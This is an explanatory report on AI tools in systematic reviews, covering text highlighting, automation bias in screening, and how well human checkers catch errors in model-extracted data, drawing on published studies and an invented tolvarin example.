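In the United States, the main standards date from 2011, and Hilkenmeier and colleagues count them among the guidelines that call for at least two screeners. The National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care* project is updating them, and its committee's task includes the appropriate use and human oversight of AI. On 23 April 2026, Thomas and Hair asked the committee to adopt Cochrane's four expectations: responsibility, proof that the tool does not harm the review, full reporting and human oversight. They did not propose a required level of accuracy.

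## Does highlighting help reviewers, and is it safer?

Few teams can prove that a model can safely exclude records or fill in forms alone. The cautious alternative is to have the model mark the relevant passages and leave every decision to the reviewer. Highlighting seems to save time, but it is safer only if reviewers still read the unmarked text, and much of the saving probably comes from skipping that text.

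Errors are easier to catch when a program highlights text than when it fills in the extraction form. Suppose a tolvarin paper reports "6.1 ± 0.28" migraine days, where 0.28 is a standard error. If the program copies 0.28 into the form as a standard deviation, a reviewer can't see the mistake from the form alone. If the program only marks the figure in the paper, the reviewer is looking at the table while writing the number down, and has a fair chance of noticing the footnote that identifies it as a standard error. Similarly, if the program marks the 260 patients whom the investigators assessed instead of the 212 they randomised, the rest of the sentence will usually make the mistake clear. And because the program excludes no studies, a bad highlight can waste a reviewer's time but can't lose a study unless the reviewer goes along with it.

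All of this concerns passages that the program did mark. A relevant passage that it failed to mark looks like any other text.

### How a program picks the passages

RobotReviewer, a free program that assesses trials' risk of bias, selects sentences already in the paper. Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace (2015), in *RobotReviewer*, trained it on Cochrane reviews, in which reviewers often justify a rating by quoting the trial report. They collected 12,808 trial reports and searched each one for the quotations. Sentences that matched a quotation counted as relevant to the kind of bias being rated, and the rest as irrelevant. A support vector machine, the kind of program behind Cochrane's trial classifier, learned which words and pairs of words distinguish relevant sentences. It then scores every sentence in a new paper and marks the one or three with the highest scores.

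Reviewers tend to quote one or two sentences even when several are relevant, so the training examples included many useful sentences labelled as irrelevant. The program therefore learned to find the kind of sentence that reviewers quote, rather than every sentence relevant to the rating.

ROBOTO2 converts each paragraph, and each signalling question in the RoB 2 tool, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, it then displays the three paragraphs closest in meaning.

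A language model can instead write out the passage that supports its answer. This is more flexible than selecting existing sentences, but the model can produce a sentence that isn't in the paper, so developers add a check. For every field on the form, *ReviewPilot* asks the model for a value, a word-for-word excerpt and a page number. Ordinary software then searches the PDF's text for the excerpt. If it finds the excerpt, it labels the field "verified" and stores the page. Otherwise, it labels the field "unverified".

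An exact search can reject a genuine quotation because a PDF has split a word across two lines, so some systems accept close matches. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which assesses whether a research paper's ideas are new, measures similarity as 2M / T, where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in both passages. Suppose the tolvarin paper reads "212 patients were randomly assigned to tolvarin or placebo" and the model returns "212 adults were randomly assigned to tolvarin or placebo". Eight of the nine words match, so the similarity is 16 / 18, or 0.89. A cut-off loose enough to allow for PDF errors might accept that, even though the one wrong word could make a trial that enrolled 16-year-olds look eligible.

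Systems also differ in how they handle quotations they can't verify. If OpenNovelty can't verify the evidence for a finding that a paper's idea is not new, it withdraws the finding. When ReviewPilot can't find the excerpt behind a decision to exclude a record, it flags the record for a person but leaves it excluded.

Neither check tests whether a genuine quotation supports the answer. If the protocol specifies migraine days at week 12 and the model quotes the week 24 result, the software will find the quotation and approve it. ReviewPilot marks a field as verified after locating one excerpt, even if the field holds several values.

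### Do the programs mark the right passages?

To test RobotReviewer's choices, Marshall and colleagues asked 20 experienced review authors to rate how relevant each sentence was to a particular kind of bias. The raters did not know whether a sentence had been picked by the program, by a Cochrane author or at random. They gave 1,731 ratings of sentences from 371 trials.

| Who chose the sentences | At least one was highly relevant | At least one was highly or somewhat relevant |
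|---|---|---|
| Cochrane authors (1.3 sentences on average) | 56.5% | 83.8% |
| RobotReviewer, best three sentences | 60.4% | 84.9% |
| RobotReviewer, best sentence only | 45.0% | 69.7% |
| Chance, one sentence | 0.5% | 3.7% |

The program's lead of 3.9 percentage points over the Cochrane authors is not statistically significant, and it offered three sentences while they quoted an average of 1.3. When limited to one sentence, it did clearly worse. Offering three is reasonable for a highlighter, since a reader can dismiss two useless sentences in seconds. For selective reporting, though, the best of the three was highly relevant in only about 5% of trials, the same as for the Cochrane authors' quotations. Judging selective reporting requires the trial's protocol, so the evidence often isn't in the paper.

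These ratings show whether the marked sentences were good, but not whether the program overlooked others. Chintalapati and colleagues measured both for ROBOTO2. Assessors rated only 615 of the 3,370 passages displayed, and judged 78% of those useful. But the program's top three passages included the one assessors had found by hand only 45.5% of the time, and its top ten included it 67.8% of the time. Another passage may sometimes have served just as well, because the assessors recorded no more than one per question. Even so, a reviewer could find most of the displayed passages useful without knowing that the best one was missing.

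Language models can leave out far more when the request is open-ended. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for every passage on the strengths, weaknesses and similar features of planning policies in ten documents. A person had found 206 relevant passages. Claude returned 26 when it worked mainly from the review's protocol, and 47 when it also had detailed definitions and examples. Fewer than half of its excerpts belonged under the heading where it put them, and one or two in each test came from a different document. Checking excerpts against the source would catch those from the wrong document but would not recover the missing passages. The researchers aimed to save effort rather than get the best possible extraction, and they ran the tests in 2024, so a team that optimised its prompts would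 probably get better results today.

### RobotReviewer in working reviewers' hands

Three studies have measured the effects of giving reviewers RobotReviewer's output. In all three, the output included a suggested rating as well as highlighted text. Any benefit could have come from the rating rather than the highlights, and so could any harm, because a suggested rating can sway the reviewer.

For *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019), Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues recruited 41 volunteers, two thirds of whom had completed at least five systematic reviews. Each assessed four trials for four kinds of bias. For two of the trials, RobotReviewer had already filled in the ratings and marked the supporting sentences. Assisted assessments took 755 seconds on average and unassisted ones 824, a difference of 8%. Comparing each person's assisted and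 unassisted times gave an estimated saving of 25%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 38%.

The volunteers changed 27 of the program's 328 ratings but edited its highlights in 126 of the 328 cases. People may spot a bad highlight more easily than a wrong rating, which is one of the main arguments for highlighting, or they may find trimming a sentence a smaller step than changing a rating. We can't tell which from this study because it did not measure whether the final ratings were correct. The program's highlights covered 90% of the text in the volunteers' final selections, but the volunteers had started from those highlights, so the figure is little help in estimating how much relevant text both missed. One of the volunteers' comments was that highlighted text might distract reviewers from scrutinising the whole paper.

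A larger trial, *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022), ran inside reviews that teams were already carrying out. For each study, one of the two reviewers, chosen at random, received a form that RobotReviewer had filled in, and the other received a blank one. The suggestions consisted of a judgement and its supporting text (Arno, Elliott and colleagues, *The effect of incorporating RobotReviewer suggestions into risk-of-bias assessments conducted within Covidence*). Seven of the 15 teams finished, with 145 studies between them. Assisted assessments were accurate 88.8% of the time and unassisted ones 90.2%, with an interval for the difference from 9.3 points worse to 6.5 points better. The researchers concluded that assistance was noninferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. The estimated saving was 1.4 minutes per assessment, but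 the interval ran from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost, so they could not tell whether assistance saved time.

Jardim, Rose and colleagues at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health planned a similar comparison in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (2022), but neither of the two project leaders they recruited wanted a fully manual group, so they could not measure time saved. Six reviewers assessed 26 trials and accepted 83% of RobotReviewer's judgements, about as often as they accepted each other's (81%). The reviewers had read the program's judgements before making their own, which would tend to raise the 83% figure. In 4% of cases, the program rated the risk as low and the reviewers finally settled on unclear or high. After seeing these results, the reviewers still preferred their usual procedure, although the less experienced ones were more positive about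 the tool.

### Highlights without suggested answers

A few studies have tested highlights on their own. The oldest used a simple list of about 80 words and phrases. From 2014, volunteers in a Cochrane project screened records from Embase, a large medical database, to find reports of randomised trials. The software marked terms common in eligible records in yellow and terms that suggested a record was ineligible in red. Noel-Storr, Dooley and Glanville compared volunteers who had the highlights with a random sample who screened without them. Their interim report, *The EMBASE project*, concludes that highlights play a significant part in speeding up screening, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

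It does report that every record with a red phrase in its title was ineligible, as were almost all records whose only yellow phrases came in the second half of the abstract. A volunteer who noticed this could start rejecting records on colour alone. A red mark is close to a suggested answer, even though the project's organisers meant the marks only as a guide.

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, ran the most careful test of highlighting alone. They paid online workers to answer one question about each text, such as whether an abstract described a study of people aged 60 or over. Two of the three questions used abstracts from a real systematic review, and the third used Amazon product reviews. Earlier workers had marked the passages that supported their answers, and two researchers had graded those highlights. In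 the first experiment, 1,337 workers saw either no highlights, all the earlier workers' highlights merged together, or a set of texts in which none, a third, two thirds or all had useful highlights.

| Question | Median accuracy without highlights | Median accuracy with useful highlights on every text | Median time per text without highlights | Shortest median time with any highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
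| Does the study involve older adults? | 67% | 78% | 12.8 seconds | 12.4 seconds |
| Does it involve technology for online social contact? | 67% | 67% | 32.5 seconds | 18.5 seconds |
| Is the product a book? | 94% | 94% | 15.6 seconds | 9.5 seconds |

None of the accuracy gains over plain text was statistically significant, including the apparent increase from 67% to 78%. Poor highlights did reduce accuracy. On the product reviews, workers who had useful highlights on only a third of the texts were significantly less accurate than every other group. On the technology question, the researchers also compared workers' scores by the quality of each abstract's highlights, using a measure from 0 to 1 that weighs precision and sensitivity equally. Workers without highlights scored 0.72, while scores on abstracts with misleading highlights ranged from 0.18 to 0.55. Some of those abstracts may have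 been confusing anyway, but the large drop suggests that readers don't reliably notice when a highlight is wrong.

The 18.5 seconds in the table comes from the group whose highlights were all useless. These workers were 43% faster than people with plain text, but significantly less accurate than the group with only useful highlights. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that they learned to ignore the highlights, but in that case they should have worked at the same speed as people with plain text. Some of the time that highlights save may therefore come from people reading less carefully, whether or not the highlights are useful.

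A second experiment used more and longer abstracts, 83% of which had useful highlights. Workers decided 34% to 44% faster with highlights, and median accuracy was 67% with or without them. One reviewer would need about 150 hours to read the 10,000 tolvarin records at 0.9 minutes each, so savings of that size would be 51 to 66 hours. Fewer workers also gave up at the start when they had highlights. With six abstracts to a page, 41% of workers with highlights continued, compared with 23% of those who saw plain text.

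In the third experiment, programs produced the highlights. Only 18% to 49% of the highlights on the review abstracts were useful, and they did not improve accuracy on any question. A program that answered questions by picking out text tended to mark something even when the abstract contained no evidence either way. The programs dated from 2018 and 2019, and a current language model would probably mark better passages. But GPT-4o's unwanted entries in the insomnia project showed that newer models can still produce something when there is nothing to find.

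The workers were not trained reviewers, and their 67% accuracy on plain text was far below the standard a review needs. Experienced reviewers may be less easily misled by bad highlights. But few reviewers read only abstract-length texts throughout a project, and they have more reason to rely on highlights in a 12-page paper.

Kern, Hienert and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Users Reading Highlighted Abstracts in a Digital Library*, recorded the eye movements of 25 people, mostly social scientists, as they searched for papers. Software highlighted the 10% of words most distinctive of each abstract, regardless of what the reader was looking for. Readers jumped between parts of the text in 68% of the highlighted abstracts and 50% of the plain ones. Overall, they spent about as long per word with highlights as without, though people who read abstracts thoroughly saved about a quarter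 of their time. Readers kept 73% of the papers they opened when abstracts had highlights and 82% when they didn't, but the study can't show whether the extra rejections were mistakes. Four people mentioned the risk of overlooking important terms that weren't highlighted. In early tests of *Scim* (2022), a tool that highlights passages to help people skim papers, some readers distrusted the program's choices and thought they might trust other researchers' highlights more.

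### Tests with language models

No published trial seems to have given reviewers a language model's highlights without its answers. The closest tests are smaller than the RobotReviewer studies and have the same problem.

*An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) describes a program that, for each criterion, marks the relevant passages in a paper and adds a model's verdict, confidence and short explanation. In a pilot with three expert reviewers, the program and the reviewers agreed 91% of the time, and the average time per paper fell from 20 minutes to under one. That is too little time to read a full paper, so the reviewers must have been judging the excerpts and explanations. They could quickly check what the program found, but would have had little chance of noticing what it left out.

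ROBOTO2's assessors saw the marked paragraphs and a suggested answer, then from GPT-3.5, and they replaced the answer 42.4% of the time. They reported spending the time they saved on finding and judging more evidence, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure whether the assessments improved. In a small pilot of LEADS by Wang and colleagues, people extracting data found that the model's answers needed checking but helped them locate the right part of the paper, much as a highlight would.

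### The text that nobody marked

*Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026), a commentary on using AI for data extraction, raises the main objection to highlighting. Even if an AI only locates information and a person extracts it, the person may prioritize the marked text over the rest. The commentary contains no data, and Macnamara presents the effect as something to investigate. The idea fits older findings on reading cited by Ramírez and colleagues. Students remembered passages highlighted by someone else better than they remembered the rest of the text, and inappropriate highlighting could impair their understanding.

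Macnamara also warns of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which people believe they have considered everything when they have seen only what the AI showed them. A careful reviewer checks a trial's supplementary files, its registration and earlier versions of the paper. If the separate results for adults in a tolvarin trial are in a supplementary file and the program highlights only the main PDF, a reviewer who reads only that PDF, however closely, will miss them.

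To test for such bias, Macnamara proposes randomly assigning skilled researchers to work with an AI as an assistant, as an independent second coder, as a judge, or without any AI. Macnamara predicts that people will defer least to an assistant, which would favour highlighting if it is right. But an assistant can still suggest answers, so the experiment would need another group that received only highlights.

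An invented example shows how much depends on the unmarked text. Suppose each of the 1,000 values in the tolvarin review comes from one passage. The model marks 900 of these passages and misses 100. A reviewer overlooks 2% of the marked passages and, when reading the whole paper, 10% of the unmarked ones.

| How the team works | Missed among the 900 that the model can find | Missed among the other 100 | Total missed |
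|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0 | 100 | 100 (10%) |
| A reviewer reads only the highlights | 18 | 100 | 118 (11.8%) |
| A reviewer reads whole papers without highlights | 90 | 10 | 100 (10%) |
| A reviewer reads whole papers with highlights | 18 | 10 | 28 (2.8%) |

A reviewer who reads only the highlights misses more than the model does, because they never see the passages it failed to mark and may overlook some that it did mark. They can still help by rejecting irrelevant highlights and interpreting the rest correctly. Reading the full papers with highlights works much better than using either the model or a reviewer alone, but it saves little time because the reviewer still has to read all 50 papers.

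The 2.8% figure holds only if highlights don't change how people read the rest of the page. If Macnamara is right, they do. If the reviewer found only half of the unmarked passages, the total missed would rise to 68. The advantage over reading without highlights would disappear if the reviewer found only 18% of them. The greater danger is that a reviewer with a deadline stops reading the unmarked text altogether, which would put the team in the second row of the table instead of the last.

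For data extraction, a reviewer could use the highlights and search the paper only for items that have none. These are easy to spot because the form has a fixed list of fields. In the extraction tests by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, about 88% of the models' errors were missing values. If highlights failed in the same way, about 88 of the 100 missed passages would leave a field without a highlight, fewer than two per paper, and the reviewer would find about 79 of them. In the other 12 cases, the model would have marked a wrong passage. If the reviewer noticed none of these, the total missed would be about 39. This would be nearly as good as reading everything and take much less work.

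In risk-of-bias assessment, reviewers often can't tell from the highlights that the model has missed something. Suppose it marks "double-blind" and "identical tablets" in the methods section of a tolvarin trial, but not a sentence in the discussion reporting that most patients guessed their treatment from its bitter taste. Both highlights are accurate and seem to answer the question, so a reviewer in a hurry would rate the blinding as adequate without reading further.

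## Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Most tools now go beyond highlighting text and supply the answer, which the reviewer would otherwise have to work out. The rules on AI in reviews rely mainly on human verification to catch wrong answers, which works only if reviewers overrule the machine when they should. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's wrong suggestions automation bias, and the evidence for it is stronger in screening than in data extraction.

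### Screening with a verdict on the page

Researchers at Utrecht University tested automation bias in screening in a set of experiments with 977 participants, reported in *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026). Western graduate students, Western professionals and Asian holders of a bachelor's degree did a realistic abstract-screening task. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. Each participant saw some abstracts with a prestigious journal's name, some with a less prestigious one and some with none.

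The AI's appraisals strongly and consistently influenced decisions in all three populations. People in the recommendation group apparently saw the AI approve relevant and irrelevant abstracts alike, so its advice could not help them decide which to keep. The journal's name mattered much less. Its main effect was to make participants wrongly include more irrelevant abstracts when these were labelled with a prestigious journal.

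Trained reviewers may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers experiments on AI systems that explain their outputs. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. Some of the Utrecht participants were professionals, but screening abstracts was not necessarily part of their work.

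Following the machine can still leave a reviewer better off, if the machine is good enough. Write *s* for the model's sensitivity, *a* for the chance that a person keeps an eligible trial the model recommends, and *b* for the chance that they keep one it rejects. Then:

Sensitivity of the person with the model = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a tolvarin screener keeps 97% of the eligible trials that the model recommends but only half of those it rejects. If the model has 90% sensitivity, the screener finds 92% of the eligible trials, or about 46 of 50. Working alone with the 86.6% sensitivity of Gartlehner's single screeners, the same person would find about 43. But with GPT-5's 52% sensitivity from the psychosis review, the screener finds only 74%, or about 37. The model helps only if its sensitivity is above about 78%, and a team in the middle of a review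 does not know whether it is.

The published tests of AI-assisted screening used fairly good models and easy conditions. Wang and colleagues, who built LEADS, asked 14 doctors to choose ten papers from a list of 30 for each of ten review topics. On a random half of the topics, the doctors also saw LEADS's ranking and its explanation for each criterion. They found 81% of the included studies with this help and 77% without it, and their average time per topic fell from 580 to 449 seconds. The doctors said the scores were most useful for quickly rejecting the lowest-rated papers and accepting the highest-rated ones, which is safe only if those scores are right.

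The advantage looked greatest on the hardest topics, those that took more than 15 minutes, where sensitivity was 89% with LEADS and 76% without. However, Wang and colleagues sorted topics by the time the doctors spent on them, and LEADS changed that time, so the topics compared with and without LEADS may not have been equally hard.

In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two participants picked ten papers from each list of 100, and the system had already ranked half of the lists. On the ranked lists, their sensitivity was 71.4% higher in relative terms and they took 44.2% less time. Someone who copied the system's top ten would also have done better. Neither test counted how often people followed a wrong verdict, and neither included the long runs of ineligible records found in a real search.

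### Extraction with a human check

The best evidence for human verification comes from data extraction. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared extraction by Claude, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. The study covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies in six reviews already under way. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced an answer settled the differences.

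| Measure | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity, the share of reported items that the form captured correctly | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, which would be about 34 hours over the 50 tolvarin trials, although the teams found it hard to track their time consistently. The difference in major errors is too small to mean much. The two-percentage-point gain in accuracy is clearer, although adjudicators had to use judgement in classifying errors. In their preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner and colleagues concluded that a model can improve accuracy and save time. In the journal version they wrote more cautiously that the method "may offer a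 viable, more efficient alternative" to human work.

Both methods often missed items, their most frequent error, but rarely entered a wrong value. Cochrane's CESAR study drops any tool whose extraction sensitivity is below 92%, which would rule out both methods if the study counts errors in the same way.

The teams used three versions of Claude, the newest being 3.5 Sonnet, so their results are weak evidence about current models. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for a study of a newer model, now under way, that uses 100 Canadian paediatric trials. In one team, a person will extract the data and a colleague will verify it. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 will extract the data and a person will verify it. The protocol appeared in June, and no results have appeared yet.

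Its adjudicator will look only at items on which the two teams disagree, so nobody will notice if both teams mistakenly record the same standard error as a standard deviation.

*Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomised trial that should give a more direct answer. Participants will be randomly assigned either to check an AI's extraction alone or to extract the data in pairs, the traditional method. The human-only group will have twice as many people, presumably because each extraction there needs two. Everyone will extract event counts and group sizes from ten trials, and the main outcome is the share of correct extractions. The team planned to publish in 2026, but no results have appeared so far.

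### How many errors do the checkers correct?

Gartlehner compared finished forms. The final accuracy would look the same whether Claude made few mistakes that the checkers left uncorrected or many that they mostly fixed. To tell which happened, a researcher has to score the model's answers before and after the human check.

*Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment* (2025) comes close to doing that. On 107 trials of complementary medicine, two models were at least 95% accurate alone and at least 97% accurate with human help. If the figures were exactly 95% and 97%, the tolvarin team would start with 50 wrong values out of 1,000, and its checkers would remove two in five, leaving 30.

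LEADS was much less accurate on its own, which gave its users more to correct. In a separate hand-checked test, it got 66.2% of study characteristics and 56.7% of trial results right. Two medical researchers who used its answers as a reference reached 85% accuracy, compared with 80% without them. Unless LEADS did better on their papers than in that test, they must have corrected more than half of its errors.

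People are not very good at checking each other's work either. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 postgraduate students extract results from ten drug trials or ten trials of other treatments, followed by a round of double-checking. According to their preprint, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), the error rate per trial fell by about a third but stayed around 40% or more. The table shows these results. Its last column is a rough calculation, and only the shares of errors removed are comparable because the rows use different units.

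| What people checked | Error rate before the check | Error rate after the check | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' data on complementary medicine | About 5% of items | About 3% of items | 40% |
| LEADS's answers | 34% to 43% of items, in a separate test | 15% of items | 56% to 65% |
| Students' data on drug trials | 65% of trials | 45% of trials | 31% |
| Students' data on other trials | 60% of trials | 40% of trials | 34% |

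In all these tests, human checkers caught a substantial share of the errors but also missed a substantial share. Students are probably worse checkers than experienced reviewers, but the medical researchers who used LEADS still finished with 15% of items wrong.

Whether reviewers catch a mistake also depends on the kind of error. In a test of Claude 2 that Cochrane uses in its training slides, the model made six errors across 160 items from ten trial reports. It invented data for one treatment group, rounded one standard deviation wrongly and missed four items. A checker who compares each entry with the paper has a good chance of catching the first two errors. To catch the missed items, the checker must also look in the paper for data that the form lacks. In his slides for the EPPI Centre, a London group that develops review methods, Gartlehner adds that the papers in this test had only three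 missing values, so it could hardly show how often the model invents a number when the paper doesn't report one.

Checkers also differ in how much effort they make. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* used 20 articles on cancer treatments. The model took 4.5 minutes per article and the human check took another 60, compared with about 240 for people working alone. In the complementary medicine study, extraction with human help took 14.7 minutes in total, compared with 86.9 for the conventional method. Fifteen minutes is enough to compare the entries with the paper, but probably not to read the paper for what the model missed.

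Familiarity with a paper can distort these times, because reviewers may save time by remembering what they read. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, which tested an older extraction program, avoided this problem by having each reviewer use the program only on trials they had not already read.

### Why a wrong exclusion is harder to catch

The Utrecht experiments and Gartlehner's study are compatible because the checkers had different jobs. If a model enters 104 patients for the tolvarin group and quotes the sentence, the checker only has to find that sentence, and anyone who reads it carefully will get the same answer. When a model rejects an abstract, there is no single sentence to compare with the verdict, so the checker has to read the abstract and apply the criteria again, which is the whole task of screening.

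Checking every exclusion removes most of the time saved. The program at the start of the tolvarin example keeps 48 of the 50 eligible trials and 1,000 ineligible records. Checking its 8,952 exclusions at 0.9 minutes each would take 134 hours, compared with 150 hours for one person to screen every record.

Checking the excluded records is also dull, because only two of the 8,952 are eligible, or about one in 4,500. A person who has confirmed a thousand correct rejections in a row has good reason to trust the next one. In extraction, otto-SR's error rate is about 7%, so a checker would encounter a mistake roughly every 14 values, often enough to stay suspicious.

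Most teams therefore check only what the program keeps, so a wrong exclusion carries over to the next stage unnoticed. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* measured the effect of this using gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model.

| Who screened | Sensitivity at the end of full-text screening | F1, which weighs precision and sensitivity equally |
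|---|---|---|
| The model screened abstracts, then full papers | 81% | 0.77 |
| Experts screened abstracts, then the model screened full papers | 92% | 0.87 |
| The model screened all the full papers, with no abstract stage | 89% | 0.73 |

Using human decisions on abstracts recovered more than half of the lost studies, though the comparison favours the experts because their decisions were the reference standard. Skipping the abstract stage recovered almost as many, but it raised the model's running time from 4.16 to 9.55 hours and the cost of converting papers to text from $36.60 to $303.20. It also left more ineligible papers for people to remove. For a review that can obtain every paper, a few hundred dollars is still a low price for recovering 8% of the evidence.

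### Keeping the reviewer independent

*AISysRev* (2025) describes a tool with a common layout, in which the reviewer works through abstracts one by one with several models' recommendations alongside. Its developers limit the models to suggestions because models make mistakes. Given the Utrecht results, though, showing reviewers the suggestions before they decide looks like the weak point of this layout.

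Alternatively, the reviewer could decide first. If the tolvarin screener records a verdict without seeing the model's, and the team keeps every trial that either of them wants, the model can't sway the screener towards excluding one. If the screener has 86.6% sensitivity, the model has 90%, and their mistakes are independent, together they would miss 0.134 × 0.10, or 1.3%, of the eligible trials. Even with a model at 52% sensitivity, they would miss only 6.4%, whereas the deferential screener in the earlier example missed 26%. Real mistakes are correlated, so the true losses would be higher. The team would also have more ineligible records to read.

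Some teams already work this way. For *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two reviewers independently extracted all the data before looking at Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* proposes a version that needs less human work, in which an AI tool replaces the second extractor, who settles the differences instead. The tools it tested invented seven values, 4% of the data. An invented value should stand out, because the human extractor's form will be blank or have a different number in the same place.

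Neither example tests whether deciding first reduces errors. The best indirect evidence is Vivekanantha's trial of GPT-5 as a third reviewer, where an independent model exposed four mistakes that two people had made together. A reviewer can still drop a correct answer after seeing that the machine disagrees, so the first answer needs to stay on record and someone else should settle the conflict. Another drawback is that the reviewer still does a full share of the work, so the team saves at most the second reviewer's time.

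Another design saves more work by showing people mainly the records on which two models disagree. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of software that analyses students' comments on teaching, a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model screened the abstracts independently. People then handled the disagreements, doubtful records and records without abstracts. Human screening removed 223 of the 1,707 records in the pool labelled for inclusion. As with Hilkenmeier's agreement rule, nobody looked at the records that both models rejected. PRISMA, the standard checklist for reporting reviews, does at least include an item for how many records a tool excluded and how many a person did.

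In data extraction, a program can send people only the uncertain values. *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews* tested this by replaying old extraction tasks. The program accepted high-confidence values without review and passed 154 doubtful ones on for checking. Final accuracy was 98.2%, with a third less effort than checking every value. But the simulation assumed that people corrected every error in the values they checked, so all the remaining errors, about 18 in the tolvarin review, were among the unchecked values. Checkers who remove only two errors in five would leave more errors.

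Planting known errors would show what share of mistakes checkers catch. Suppose the tolvarin team secretly changes 30 of the 1,000 extracted values, swapping some treatment groups and deleting some subgroup results. If the checker catches 24 of them, the detection rate is about 80%. If the same person also corrected 40 of the model's own errors, there were probably about 50 to begin with, and about ten remain. With only 30 planted errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 63% to 90%, so anywhere from four to about 24 of the model's errors could plausibly remain.

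The method would also work for screening. The team could put known eligible trials among the records marked "exclude" and count how many the reviewer catches. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the team must restore the true values afterwards. Reviewers who know that some errors are planted may also check more carefully, which would help as long as the team keeps planting them.

No published study seems to have tested whether human reviewers catch planted errors. The closest plan is in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 protocol, where the researchers will give the model a mixture of its own correct and incorrect extractions and ask it to find the mistakes. If it misses them, they will point to the wrong items and ask again. This will show only whether a model can check its own work.

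Gartlehner's CESAR study could partly answer this question without planting errors. It will test AI tools in both semi-automated and fully automated versions of the same tasks. If the same tool runs both ways on the same papers, the difference in results will show how much the human check adds. The answer will probably be clearer for extraction than for screening, because an updated review may contain hundreds of values to check but only a handful of new eligible studies that could be missed.
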